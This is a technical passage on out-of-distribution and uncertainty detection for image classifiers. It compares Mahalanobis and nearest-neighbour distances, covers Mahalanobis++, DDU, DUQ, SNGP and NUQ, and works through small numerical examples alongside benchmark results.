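Distance scores are computed from the representation itself, so they can reflect information that the head doesn't use. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, compared them with logit-based scores on a single network. They trained a ResNet-18, a small image classifier with 18 layers, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and it classified 94.2% of the test images correctly. They then computed MSP and energy, along with Mahalanobis distance, which assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud, and distance to the k-th nearest training example, which makes no assumption about the shape of the data.

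### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis detector comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. For a training set of N images, of which N_c belong to class c, it works as follows:

1. Average the representations of each class to get the class means: μ_c = (1/N_c) Σ φ(xᵢ), summing over the images of class c.
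2. Subtract from every representation the mean of its own class, and compute a single covariance matrix from all the differences: S = (1/N) Σ (φ(xᵢ) − μ_c)(φ(xᵢ) − μ_c)ᵀ, summing over all images.
3. For a new input, compute the squared distance to each class mean, d_c(x) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c), and use the smallest as the uncertainty score.

The inverse matrix S⁻¹ scales each displacement relative to how much the classes normally vary in that direction. Suppose they have a variance of 4 along the first coordinate and 0.25 along the second. Moving 2 units from the mean along the first coordinate gives a squared distance of 2²/4 = 1, while moving 2 units along the second gives 2²/0.25 = 16. In the two-class plane both variances are 1, so Mahalanobis distance equals ordinary distance.

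For a Gaussian class, the log density at φ(x) is −½d_c(x) plus a constant that depends only on S. All classes share S, so the class with the nearest mean also has the highest density at φ(x).

Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian assumption by a link to softmax. Expanding the distance gives:

d_c(x) = φ(x)ᵀS⁻¹φ(x) − 2μ_cᵀS⁻¹φ(x) + μ_cᵀS⁻¹μ_c

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when Bayes' rule turns densities into class probabilities. The rest is linear in φ(x), so the class probabilities are a softmax over linear logits, as in an ordinary head. Distance can detect what softmax misses because it includes the cancelled term. In the plane, this term equals x₁² + x₂² and puts (2,8) far from both classes.

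Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to a softmax head, but the converse does not follow. Multiplying every class density by the same function of φ(x) leaves the class probabilities unchanged, so many non-Gaussian shapes fit the same head. As further support for the Gaussian assumption, Lee and colleagues classified test images by the nearest class mean and matched the accuracy of the softmax head. This is evidence that the means are well placed, but it is little evidence about the shape of the class distributions. Sun and colleagues tested the features of each class for normality and rejected it at the 5% level.

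### Additions in the 2018 detector

The full detector of 2018 did more than measure one distance. It first changed every pixel of the input by a small amount ε in the direction that brought the representation closer to the nearest class mean, then recomputed the score. This tended to widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. It also computed a separate Mahalanobis distance at several depths of the network and combined them in a weighted sum. Lee and colleagues measured the effect of each addition on a 34-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, with the house numbers of SVHN as unfamiliar images:

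| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.5% | 0.899 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 45.5% | 0.939 |
| Mahalanobis with changed pixels | 7.7% | 0.983 |
| Mahalanobis at several layers | 8.6% | 0.984 |
| Mahalanobis with both additions | 3.6% | 0.991 |

Most of the improvement over the plain distance came from ε and the layer weights, which have to be tuned. Lee and colleagues tuned them on 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 images from the unfamiliar collection used for testing. When they replaced the unfamiliar images with adversarial ones, which are familiar images altered slightly to mislead the classifier, FPR95 rose from 3.6% to 24.2%, and from 8.1% to 58.1% for a network trained on CIFAR-100. The best results of 2018 therefore relied partly on advance knowledge of the outliers. According to *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), later work mostly dropped the additions and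 used only the representation just before the head.

### Distance to the k-th neighbour

The nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues replaces the means and the covariance with the training set itself:

1. Run every training image through the encoder, divide each representation by its length, and store the resulting unit vectors.
2. Encode the new image and normalise its representation in the same way.
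3. Compute its distance to every stored vector and take the k-th smallest, r_k, as the uncertainty score. For CIFAR-10, k is 50.
4. Flag the image if r_k exceeds a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images.

None of these steps uses a class label. (Some other scores do look up the labels of the neighbours, in order to catch a classifier's mistakes.)

Suppose the encoder produces two numbers for each image, the reference set holds four vectors, and k is 2. One new image has the representation (7, 7), which normalises to (0.71, 0.71), and another has (0, 3), which normalises to (0, 1).

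| Stored vector | Normalised | Distance from the first image | Distance from the second image |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8,6) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.14 | 0.89 |
| (3,4) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| (5,0) | (1, 0) | 0.77 | 1.41 |
| (0,2) | (0, 1) | 0.77 | 0 |

The second-smallest distances are 0.14 and 0.63, so a threshold of 0.3 accepts the first image and flags the second. With k = 1, the second image would have a score of 0 because one isolated training example points in the same direction. A larger k makes the score less sensitive to isolated examples.

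Without normalisation, the second-smallest distances are 5 for the first image and 3.2 for the second, which reverses their order. The first image seems far away only because its vector is long. Sun and colleagues found the same problem in real networks, where familiar images tended to have longer representations than unfamiliar ones and so lay far from each other. On an ImageNet network, omitting normalisation raised FPR95 from 38% to about 99%.

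Normalising has the drawback of discarding length. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so the score depends only on direction. Pearce and colleagues had attributed part of MSP's success to unfamiliar images having shorter representations, and a normalised distance can't use that difference.

### Why the distance estimates density

The region within r_k of a new vector contains k of the n stored vectors, a share of k/n. Dividing that share by the size of the region estimates the density there. In the example, the normalised vectors lie on a circle. The region around the first image extends about 0.14 to either side, so the density is roughly (2/4)/0.28 = 1.8. For the second image it is (2/4)/1.26 = 0.4. With m features, the unit vectors lie on the (m − 1)-dimensional surface of a sphere, and the estimate becomes:

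p̂ = k / (c · n · r_k^(m−1))

where c is a constant. The estimate falls whenever r_k grows, so ranking images by r_k gives the same order as ranking them by estimated density, and nobody needs to work out c.

Sun and colleagues prove that a threshold on r_k is equivalent to a threshold on the estimated probability that an input is familiar. The proof assumes that unfamiliar inputs are equally likely to fall anywhere outside the dense regions of the training data. This assumption fails for an encoder with feature collapse, which places unfamiliar images inside the dense regions.

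The theoretical error bound also guarantees little about the estimate at realistic sizes. It contains the term (k/n)^(1/(m−1)), which equals 0.987 for k = 50, n = 50,000 and m = 512. Halving this term would require k/n to shrink by a factor of about 2⁵¹¹. Real features may occupy far fewer than 511 dimensions, which would make the estimate better than the bound suggests, but the evidence for the method is mainly experimental.

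### Five unfamiliar collections

Sun and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 network against five collections of unfamiliar images. The figures are FPR95:

| Unfamiliar images | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | 50th neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (street numbers) | 59.66% | 54.41% | 9.24% | 27.97% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 45.21% | 10.19% | 67.73% | 18.50% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 54.57% | 27.52% | 6.02% | 24.68% |
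| Textures | 66.45% | 55.23% | 23.21% | 26.74% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 62.46% | 42.77% | 83.50% | 47.84% |
| Average | 57.67% | 38.02% | 37.94% | 29.15% |

The nearest-neighbour distance had the best average, but Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five collections. Mahalanobis distance accepted 9% of the street numbers and 84% of the Places365 scenes, compared with 28% and 48% for the nearest-neighbour distance. Energy had the lowest FPR95 of the four scores on LSUN and Places365, even though it uses only the logits.

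How the detectors rank also depends on the metric. Mahalanobis distance had a lower average AUROC than MSP (0.865 compared with 0.909), but its average FPR95 was 20 percentage points lower (better). Users seldom know which kind of unfamiliar image will appear, so the most useful property of the neighbour distance may be its worst-case performance. Its highest FPR95 was 48%, compared with 55% for energy, 66% for MSP and 84% for Mahalanobis distance.

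Sun and colleagues attribute the performance gap between the two distances to the Gaussian assumption. But their neighbour distance also normalises the representations, while the standard Mahalanobis detector does not, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that assumption.

### How the encoder was trained

In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues trained the same ResNet-18 architecture with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls together the representations of images that share a class label and pushes apart those of different classes. Average FPR95 fell to 16.52% for Mahalanobis distance and 11.07% for the neighbour distance. Both scores used normalised vectors this time, so this experiment compares them more fairly.

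Replacing the ordinary encoder with the contrastive one lowered FPR95 by 21 percentage points for Mahalanobis distance and 18 for the neighbour distance. Switching from Mahalanobis to the neighbour distance lowered it by only 9 points with the ordinary encoder and 5 with the contrastive one. The encoder's training therefore mattered more than the choice of distance. Some of the gain may come from longer training, since the contrastive encoder was trained for 500 epochs and the ordinary one for 100. On iSUN, however, changing the encoder raised the FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance from 6% to 34%.

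The neighbour score doesn't use labels, but training both encoders required them, so the FPR95 of 11% still depended on labels.

Other experiments confirm that training matters a great deal, and show that a more accurate classifier does not always have a better representation for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) followed a classifier of genetic sequences as it trained. After 50,000 steps, its test accuracy was 82.2% and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.66. After 500,000 steps, accuracy rose to 85.7%, but AUROC fell to 0.53, close to guessing.

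Müller and Hein tested four ViT-B/16 networks trained with different recipes. FPR95 ranged from 25.7% to 54.2% for Mahalanobis distance and from 38.6% to 54.3% for neighbour distance. The recipe with the best Mahalanobis result had the worst neighbour result.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) is the largest controlled comparison. It tests 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different training recipes. Average AUROC across the detectors rose with network accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard recipe, and then declined slightly. Some recipes that raise accuracy, such as training on blends of two images, compress the feature space and increase the overlap between the features of familiar and unfamiliar images. Scores based on feature geometry were more robust than those based on outputs, but no detector was best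 for every recipe.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren and colleagues proposed a correction for unfamiliar images that resemble the known classes. They fit one more Gaussian to the whole training set, ignoring the class labels, and subtract the distance to it:

relative distance = d_c(x) − d₀(x)

Here d₀ is the Mahalanobis distance to the extra Gaussian, and the score is again the smallest value over the classes. The subtraction amounts to a likelihood ratio between a class and the data as a whole. Feature directions in which the classes do not differ add about the same amount to both distances, so their contributions cancel. AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.81 with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar, and from 0.53 to 0.69 for the fully trained genetic classifier.

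The two-class plane shows what this correction gives up. Over both classes together, the first coordinate has a variance of 5 (1 within each class, plus 4 from the separation of the centres) and the second a variance of 1. So d₀ = x₁²/5 + x₂², and the relative distance to class A is:

(x₁ − 2)² + x₂² − x₁²/5 − x₂² = (x₁ − 2)² − x₁²/5

Relative distance does not depend on the second coordinate here, just as the softmax did not. The remote point (2,8) and the centre of class A both score −0.8, while the ambiguous point (0,0) scores 4. In this example, relative distance detects ambiguity but misses the kind of unfamiliarity that plain distance was meant to detect.

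The correction also helps less when the encoder has already adapted to the task. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a broadly pretrained vision network on CIFAR-100. Plain distance then separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 0.944, slightly above the 0.931 for relative distance. Before fine-tuning, the AUROC was 0.67 for plain distance and 0.80 for relative distance.

### Mahalanobis++

Mahalanobis distance works very well on some ImageNet networks and badly on others of similar accuracy. Müller and Hein traced the difference to the lengths of the representations. If a class were Gaussian in about a thousand dimensions, its representations would all have nearly the same length. In the networks where the method failed, lengths varied widely within and between classes.

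A shared covariance averages over tight and loose classes, so it can understate how far a point is from a tight class. Suppose one class has a variance of 1 in some direction and an equally common class has 9, so the shared variance is 5. A point 4 units from the centre of the tight class has a squared distance of 16/1 = 16 using that class's own variance, but 16/5 = 3.2 using the shared one. In the SwinV2-B network, any image with a short representation vector received a low distance, whether it was familiar or not. Plain black or single-colour images often produce short vectors, which helps explain why Mahalanobis detectors sometimes accept them as familiar.

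Mahalanobis++ divides every representation by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. The nearest-neighbour detector already included this step. On NINCO, a collection of unfamiliar photographs that its makers had checked to make sure they contained no ImageNet classes, normalisation cut the FPR95 of SwinV2-B from 58.2% to 31.3%. It also reduced the network's failures on 17 tests with artificial images from 10 to none.

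Across 44 ImageNet networks and five unfamiliar collections, average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. The nearest-neighbour distance averaged 48.9% and MSP 52.7%. Results got slightly worse for three networks, two of which came from a training recipe that already produced representations of fairly even length.

These results change the interpretation of the 2022 experiment, because the Gaussian assumption no longer looks like a serious handicap on ImageNet when both distances use normalised vectors. Even on contrastively trained encoders, it is unclear which distance performs better. On one such ResNet-50, Sun and colleagues reported an FPR95 of 63.2% for normalised Mahalanobis distance and 38.5% for the neighbour distance. On another, Müller and Hein found 44.5% for normalised Mahalanobis distance and 47.0% for the neighbour distance. The two tests used different sets of unfamiliar images,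 which may explain part of the disagreement.

### Covariance estimation and hubness

A covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries. ImageNet has roughly 1,300 training images per class, so a separate matrix for each class would have zero variance in more than 700 directions and therefore no inverse. Sharing one matrix across classes avoids this by pooling all 1.28 million images. Estimation errors can still distort the distance, because it divides by the variance in each direction. If the estimate for some direction is ten times too small, that direction counts ten times too much.

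Better covariance estimates can improve Mahalanobis distance. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance and reports that this lowered the distance's average FPR95 on a ResNet-18 from 73.3% to 62.5% in four tests with unfamiliar images similar to the training classes. Another option is shrinkage, which blends the estimated matrix with a simpler one so that the result can be inverted. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, used shrinkage to give each ImageNet class its own matrix in the full feature space and added the resulting distance to Mahalanobis++. This raised AUROC on similar-looking unfamiliar images by only 0.002 to 0.009, depending on the network.

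Nearest-neighbour distance needs no covariance estimate, but in high dimensions a few stored vectors, known as hubs, can become the nearest neighbours of a disproportionate number of other points. Unfamiliar inputs can then seem close to the training data. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) cites hubness as a cause of the method's uneven results. In the paper's tests, the method's AUROC was 0.836 on one ImageNet network, Swin-B, and 0.448, worse than guessing, on another, ViT-B/16.

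The second figure probably overstates the problem. Shin and Kim obtained 0.84 with the neighbour distance on a ViT-B/16. Yang and colleagues stored only about 13 images per class, so any k above 13 makes the score depend on images from other classes. Small reference sets can work if k is reduced to match. When Sun and colleagues kept 1% of the ImageNet training set, they lowered k from 1,000 to 10, and FPR95 on the ordinary ResNet-50 barely changed, from 54.7% to 54.3%.

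### Storage and search

Nearest-neighbour distance requires much more storage than Mahalanobis distance. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Mahalanobis distance needs 1,000 class means and one matrix, which take about 25 megabytes at four bytes per number. Nearest-neighbour distance needs the training vectors, which take about 10.5 gigabytes for the full set or 105 megabytes for a 1% sample. For the CIFAR-10 network, all 50,000 vectors fit in about 100 megabytes.

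A direct search compares each new image with every stored vector, but specialised software makes this fast. Sun and colleagues measured 10.3 milliseconds per ImageNet image with the full reference set, including the pass through the network, and 7.0 with the 1% sample, the same as MSP. Their implementation of Mahalanobis distance was the slowest, at 35.8 milliseconds. Search time is therefore a smaller obstacle for the neighbour distance than storage.

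### Results since 2022

By 2026 the ranking had changed. In an earlier comparison on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for these detectors, nearest-neighbour distance had been the best of the methods that leave the network unchanged, according to *COMBOOD* (2026). In November 2026, Shin and Kim published results for a later version of that benchmark, with ImageNet as the familiar data and five unfamiliar collections. The figures are average FPR95:

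| Score | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 63.8% | 57.1% | 57.9% |
| Nearest neighbour | 47.6% | 50.3% | 49.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 44.4% | 71.9% | 45.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 43.6% | 51.2% | 44.0% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 41.2% | 39.9% | 42.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 42.6% | 59.0% | 43.3% |

Mahalanobis++ had the lowest FPR95 of these six scores on all three networks. Normalisation made the largest difference on ResNet-50, where it cut the FPR95 of plain Mahalanobis distance from 72% to 40%.

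The averages combine two quite different tasks. OpenOOD separates near-OOD collections, whose images resemble the familiar classes, from far-OOD collections, which differ more (Genç et al., 2026, *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*). On ResNet-50, Mahalanobis++ accepted 20% of far-OOD images and relative Mahalanobis++ accepted 52%. The two-class plane suggests a difference in this direction. On near-OOD images, the harder task, both accepted 69%. MSP, the older softmax score, was still slightly better on this network, accepting 66%.

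The ranking still varies between collections, as it did in 2022. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that, with Swin-T, Relative Mahalanobis++ accepted 12% of the plant and animal photographs from iNaturalist, while the neighbour distance accepted 32%. On textures, the neighbour distance did slightly better, accepting 39.7% against 40.7%.

*COMBOOD* combines the Gaussian and nearest-neighbour distances and reports statistically significant improvements over the nearest-neighbour distance alone on most of its benchmark datasets. Yang and colleagues object that the two distances come from the same representation, so a flaw in the encoder can degrade both.

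## Density and softmax in one network

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) also takes two scores from one encoder, in a single pass through the network. The density of the training data around an input's representation measures epistemic uncertainty, and the entropy of the softmax output measures aleatoric uncertainty. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) proposed the method in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* as a simplification of the earlier DUQ and SNGP, which replace the ordinary head with a specialised one. They hypothesised that a suitable encoder would make the specialised head unnecessary.

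### Feature collapse and the two-sided constraint

A classifier only has to separate its classes, so its encoder may discard everything else. If the two-class plane is the input space, an encoder that keeps only x₁ separates A from B as well as possible, but it gives the inputs (2,8) and (2,0) the same representation, so any density computed from that representation is the same for both. This is an extreme case of feature collapse, and the overlap between dogs and cats in the first section is a milder one.

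To prevent collapse, DUQ, SNGP and DDU all try to tie distances between representations to distances between inputs:

K_L · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ K_U · d(x, x′), with K_L > 0

The lower bound keeps the representations of different inputs apart. The encoder above violates it, because it maps two inputs that are 8 units apart onto the same point. The upper bound stops small changes in the input from moving the representation far. Such large movements would make the classifier generalise badly. A map that satisfies both bounds is called bi-Lipschitz.

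Residual connections help with the lower bound. A residual block computes h + g(h), where h is its input and g is a few layers. Suppose g stretches distances by at most a factor α, with α below 1. Two inputs at distance d then leave the block between (1 − α)d and (1 + α)d apart, because adding g(h) can change their distance by at most αd. With α = 0.5, a distance of 10 ends up between 5 and 15.

Spectral normalisation keeps α small by rescaling each weight matrix during training so that its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, stays below a chosen limit. This alone doesn't prevent collapse. For example, a matrix that multiplies one coordinate by 3 and another by 0.5 has a spectral norm of 3. Dividing the matrix by 3 leaves factors of 1 and 0.17, so the second coordinate shrinks even more. The lower bound comes from the residual connection, which carries h around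 the layers unchanged. VGG-16, an older image network without residual connections, lacks this bound.

Mukhoti and colleagues made two further changes to keep the encoder sensitive. A standard ResNet's shortcut keeps only one pixel in each block of four when the network shrinks the image, so they averaged all four instead. They also used leaky ReLU units, which pass on 1% of a negative value rather than replacing it with zero.

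The resulting guarantee is weak. Ten blocks with α = 0.5 could shrink a distance by a factor of about 1,000. One experiment used a spectral norm limit of 3, and the argument gives no lower bound when α is above 1. An encoder that turns the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 picture into several hundred features also can't keep every pair of possible inputs apart. At best, the constraint holds approximately for inputs that resemble real pictures, so the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

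### DUQ and SNGP

DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) comes from *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020). It gives each class c a centroid ψ_c and computes a similarity to it:

K_c = exp(−‖W_c φ(x) − ψ_c‖² / (2nσ²))

Here W_c is a learned matrix, n is the number of coordinates in the centroid, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The predicted class is the one with the largest K_c, and the uncertainty is 1 minus that value. Training pushes K_c towards 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and each centroid is a running average of its class.

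DUQ encourages the two-sided constraint with a gradient penalty, which raises the training loss when the output changes too fast or too slowly as the input moves. On two moons, a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, uncertainty estimates were significantly worse without the penalty or with a one-sided version. The penalty requires a lot of computation because training must calculate second derivatives. Mukhoti and colleagues could not get DUQ to converge on CIFAR-100.

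You can't tell from DUQ's single number whether an input is ambiguous. The number depends only on the distance to the nearest centre, so it would be the same at (0,0) and (4,0) in the plane.

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process). SNGP applies spectral normalisation to the hidden layers and replaces the linear head with an approximate Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose variance grows away from the training examples. This adds little computation per prediction. The final probabilities depend on both the logits, which reflect distance from the decision boundary, and the variance, which reflects distance from the training data. A later SNGP paper, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), argues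 that both distances are equally important. But a user can't tell from the final probabilities which distance made a prediction uncertain. Mukhoti and colleagues note that separating the two would require the covariance between classes, which SNGP does not model.

### The density formula and the decision rule

DDU keeps the ordinary softmax head and adds a density estimate after training:

1. Train a residual network with spectral normalisation in the usual way.
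2. Run the training set through the encoder. For each class c, compute the mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c of its representations, and its share π_c of the training data.
3. For a new input, compute the density q(φ(x)) = Σ_c π_c N(φ(x); μ_c, Σ_c), where N is the Gaussian density, and the entropy of the softmax output.
4. If the density is below a threshold, treat the input as unfamiliar and disregard the softmax output. Otherwise use the prediction, and treat the input as ambiguous if the entropy is high.

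DDU sets its density threshold at the value that 99% of training examples exceed. It needs class labels to fit the Gaussians, but it doesn't need unfamiliar images. Unlike the standard Mahalanobis detector, it gives each class its own covariance matrix and adds up the densities of all classes.

In the two-class plane, with the true densities, the threshold is a log density of about −7:

| Representation | Log density | Softmax entropy | Result |
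|---|---|---|---|
| (2,0) | −2.5 | 0.003 | Familiar and clear |
| (0,0) | −3.8 | 0.693 | Familiar but ambiguous |
| (2,8) | −34.5 | 0.003 | Unfamiliar |

Entropy alone can't separate the first row from the third, and density alone distinguishes the first two only slightly.

### Ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing

Common benchmarks contain few ambiguous images, so a score that doesn't separate ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones can still do well on them. Mukhoti and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST to expose this failure. They used a generative model to blend pairs of handwritten digits into images with several plausible labels, then mixed 60,000 of these with the 60,000 ordinary MNIST training digits. For unfamiliar inputs, they used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing.

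The figures below are AUROCs for separating clothing from digits of both kinds:

| Network | Softmax entropy | Density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet (a small early image network) | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16 | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 0.830 | 0.999 |

Softmax entropy did about equally well on all three networks, because many ambiguous digits had entropies as high as the clothing's. Density ranged from worse than entropy to almost perfect, depending on the encoder. Density did not separate clear digits from ambiguous ones, which is what entropy is used for.

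This experiment changed the architecture and the normalisation together, so it can't show which of them mattered. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, repeated it and included a ResNet-18 without spectral normalisation. Density had an AUROC of 0.99 on the ResNet-18 with or without normalisation, compared with 0.93 on VGG-16. With normalisation, the AUROC of softmax entropy for separating ambiguous digits from clear ones fell from 0.97 to 0.84.

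The distinction is useful in active learning, where labelling an ambiguous picture teaches the network little. Mukhoti and colleagues used a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. When they chose which pictures to label by density, test accuracy reached 70% with 240 labelled examples. When they chose by softmax entropy, accuracy never rose much above 50%. The gap was smaller on ordinary MNIST, where ambiguity is rare. There, the network reached 90% accuracy with 160 examples chosen by density, compared with 245 chosen by softmax entropy.

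### CIFAR-10 over 25 runs

The main comparison used Wide-ResNet-28-10, a 28-layer wide residual network, trained on CIFAR-10. The figures are AUROCs averaged over 25 runs. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

| Method | Street numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.9444 | 0.8939 | 0.8842 |
| DUQ | 0.9371 | 0.8592 | 0.8683 |
| SNGP | 0.9400 | 0.9113 | 0.8997 |
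| Density without spectral normalisation | 0.9608 | 0.9094 | 0.9062 |
| DDU | 0.9786 | 0.9134 | 0.9107 |
| Ensemble of five networks (entropy) | 0.9773 | 0.9213 | 0.9006 |

DDU, which uses a single network, matched a five-network ensemble at detecting out-of-distribution images. Its lead on SVHN was smaller than the error reported for either average. The ensemble did better on CIFAR-100, and DDU did better on Tiny ImageNet. DDU's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.97%, practically the same as the ordinary network's 95.98%, but the ensemble reached 96.59%.

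Density without spectral normalisation, in the fourth row, achieves about half of DDU's gain over softmax entropy on the street numbers, and about four-fifths on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, whose pictures are more like those of CIFAR-10. Mukhoti and colleagues call the effect of normalisation small and suggest that residual connections matter more. The VGG-16 results are consistent with this. Density had an AUROC of about 0.89 on the street numbers with or without normalisation, below the 0.93 of an ensemble of VGG-16 networks.

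Normalisation made a larger difference with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and Tiny ImageNet as the unfamiliar data. It raised density's AUROC from 0.781, which was worse than softmax entropy's 0.815, to 0.831. On the street numbers, density's AUROC was 0.875 with or without normalisation.

### Why use two estimators

Mukhoti and colleagues argue for keeping the softmax head, even though a set of class Gaussians can produce class probabilities as well as a density, because the two tasks have different objectives. A classifier should maximise log p(y | φ(x)), the log probability of the correct label given the representation, while a density model should maximise log q(φ(x)), the log density of the representation itself. Fitting one Gaussian per class maximises the sum of the two, which need not maximise either one.

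When the classes are Gaussian, as in the plane example, the same formula gives exact densities and exact class probabilities. The two conflict when the model is wrong. In a synthetic example with three classes and 4% of the labels wrong, the fitted Gaussians gave one class nearly all the probability at a point that label noise had made ambiguous.

On CIFAR-10, the mismatch affected calibration more than accuracy. Class probabilities from the Gaussians had an expected calibration error of 4.1%, compared with 2.2% for the softmax head. Accuracy was 95.9% with the Gaussians and 96.0% with the softmax head. These figures are from before temperature scaling, which might narrow the calibration gap.

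Mukhoti and colleagues also explain why softmax entropy is an unreliable measure of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose an ensemble's average prediction has an entropy of 0.6 for each of two inputs, but the mutual information, which measures how much the networks disagree, is 0.4 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The average entropy of the individual networks must then be 0.2 for the first input and 0.5 for the second. At least one network therefore has lower entropy on the first input, even though the ensemble's networks disagree more about it. Using that network's entropy alone would rank the two inputs in the wrong order of epistemic uncertainty. When Mukhoti and colleagues trained 30 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on images of street numbers, the distribution of softmax entropies varied considerably between networks.

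### Errors on corrupted pictures

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested whether such scores predict mistakes when the data gradually change. They trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. They use "calibration" in a loose sense here, for the ability to rank correct predictions above wrong ones, because DDU's density is not a probability of being right. The AUROCs for that ranking were:

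| Method | AUROC for detecting errors |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 |
| SNGP | 0.833 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 |
| DUQ | 0.773 |
| DDU density | 0.673 |

DDU did even worse when the network had to classify every pixel of simulated street scenes with a lower sun and heavier rain. Its AUROC was 0.467, slightly below chance, compared with 0.854 for softmax entropy. SNGP was the only single-pass method that consistently matched or beat softmax entropy, and also the only one in the comparison whose uncertainty came from its predicted probabilities.

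Mukhoti and colleagues had used the same corrupted CIFAR-10 images and found that DDU was the best single-pass method. The results are compatible because Mukhoti and colleagues tested OOD detection, separating corrupted images from clean ones, while Postels and colleagues tested error detection. Postels and colleagues also scored density alone, whereas DDU's decision rule uses softmax entropy for inputs that pass the density threshold. Their results are strong evidence against using density by itself to predict errors, but they didn't test the combined rule.

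Their second criticism is that strengthening the constraint had no clear relationship with better uncertainty in DUQ, SNGP and DDU, although it should improve uncertainty if the constraint works as intended. They suspect the underlying distance, which compares images pixel by pixel. A photograph and a copy shifted a few pixels to the left can be far apart by this measure even though they show the same thing. An encoder that faithfully preserved such distances would therefore preserve a lot of irrelevant variation.

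### A nonparametric alternative

DDU's Gaussians need enough examples per class to estimate a covariance matrix, and real classes may have other shapes. Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, replace them with a Nadaraya-Watson estimate, a weighted vote among stored training examples. The method is known as NUQ. Write z for the features of the new input and zᵢ for those of training example i, whose label is yᵢ. The estimated probability of class c is:

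p̂(c | z) = Σᵢ 1[yᵢ = c] K(z − zᵢ) / Σᵢ K(z − zᵢ)

The weight K falls with distance, usually along a Gaussian curve, and 1[yᵢ = c] is 1 if example i belongs to class c and 0 otherwise. Suppose three neighbours have weights of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, the first two from class A and the third from class B. The estimated probability of A is then 1.4/2.0 = 0.7. Only near neighbours have much weight, so the method leaves out the rest of the training set.

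The uncertainty score starts from the probability that the prediction is wrong. One part of that risk would remain even for the best possible classifier. In the example it is 0.3, the estimated probability of B, and NUQ uses it as aleatoric uncertainty. The other part arises because p̂ may differ from the true probability. With two classes, the extra risk is at most twice that difference. For large samples the difference is approximately Gaussian, which gives an expected bound of:

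U_e = 2 √(2/π) · √(C · p̂(1 − p̂) / (N · q(z)))

Here p̂ is the estimated probability of either class, N is the number of training examples, q(z) is the density at z, and C depends only on the choice of K. NUQ uses U_e as epistemic uncertainty. U_e rises tenfold when the density falls by a factor of 100, and it shrinks as N grows. Total uncertainty is the sum of the two parts, which can be added because both are on the scale of an error probability, unlike DDU's density and entropy.

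U_e can be zero even for an input far from the data, because p̂(1 − p̂) is zero whenever all the neighbours that count belong to one class. An implementation has to keep the estimated probabilities away from 0 and 1 to avoid this. The derivation also assumes that a given input has the same class probabilities in testing as in training, which isn't true of an input from a new class.

In most of their experiments, Kotelevskii and colleagues compute NUQ from the logits rather than from the representation before the head. This can discard the information a density score is meant to add. For example, with the head from the two-class plane, NUQ computed from the logits would give (2,8) the same score as (2,0).

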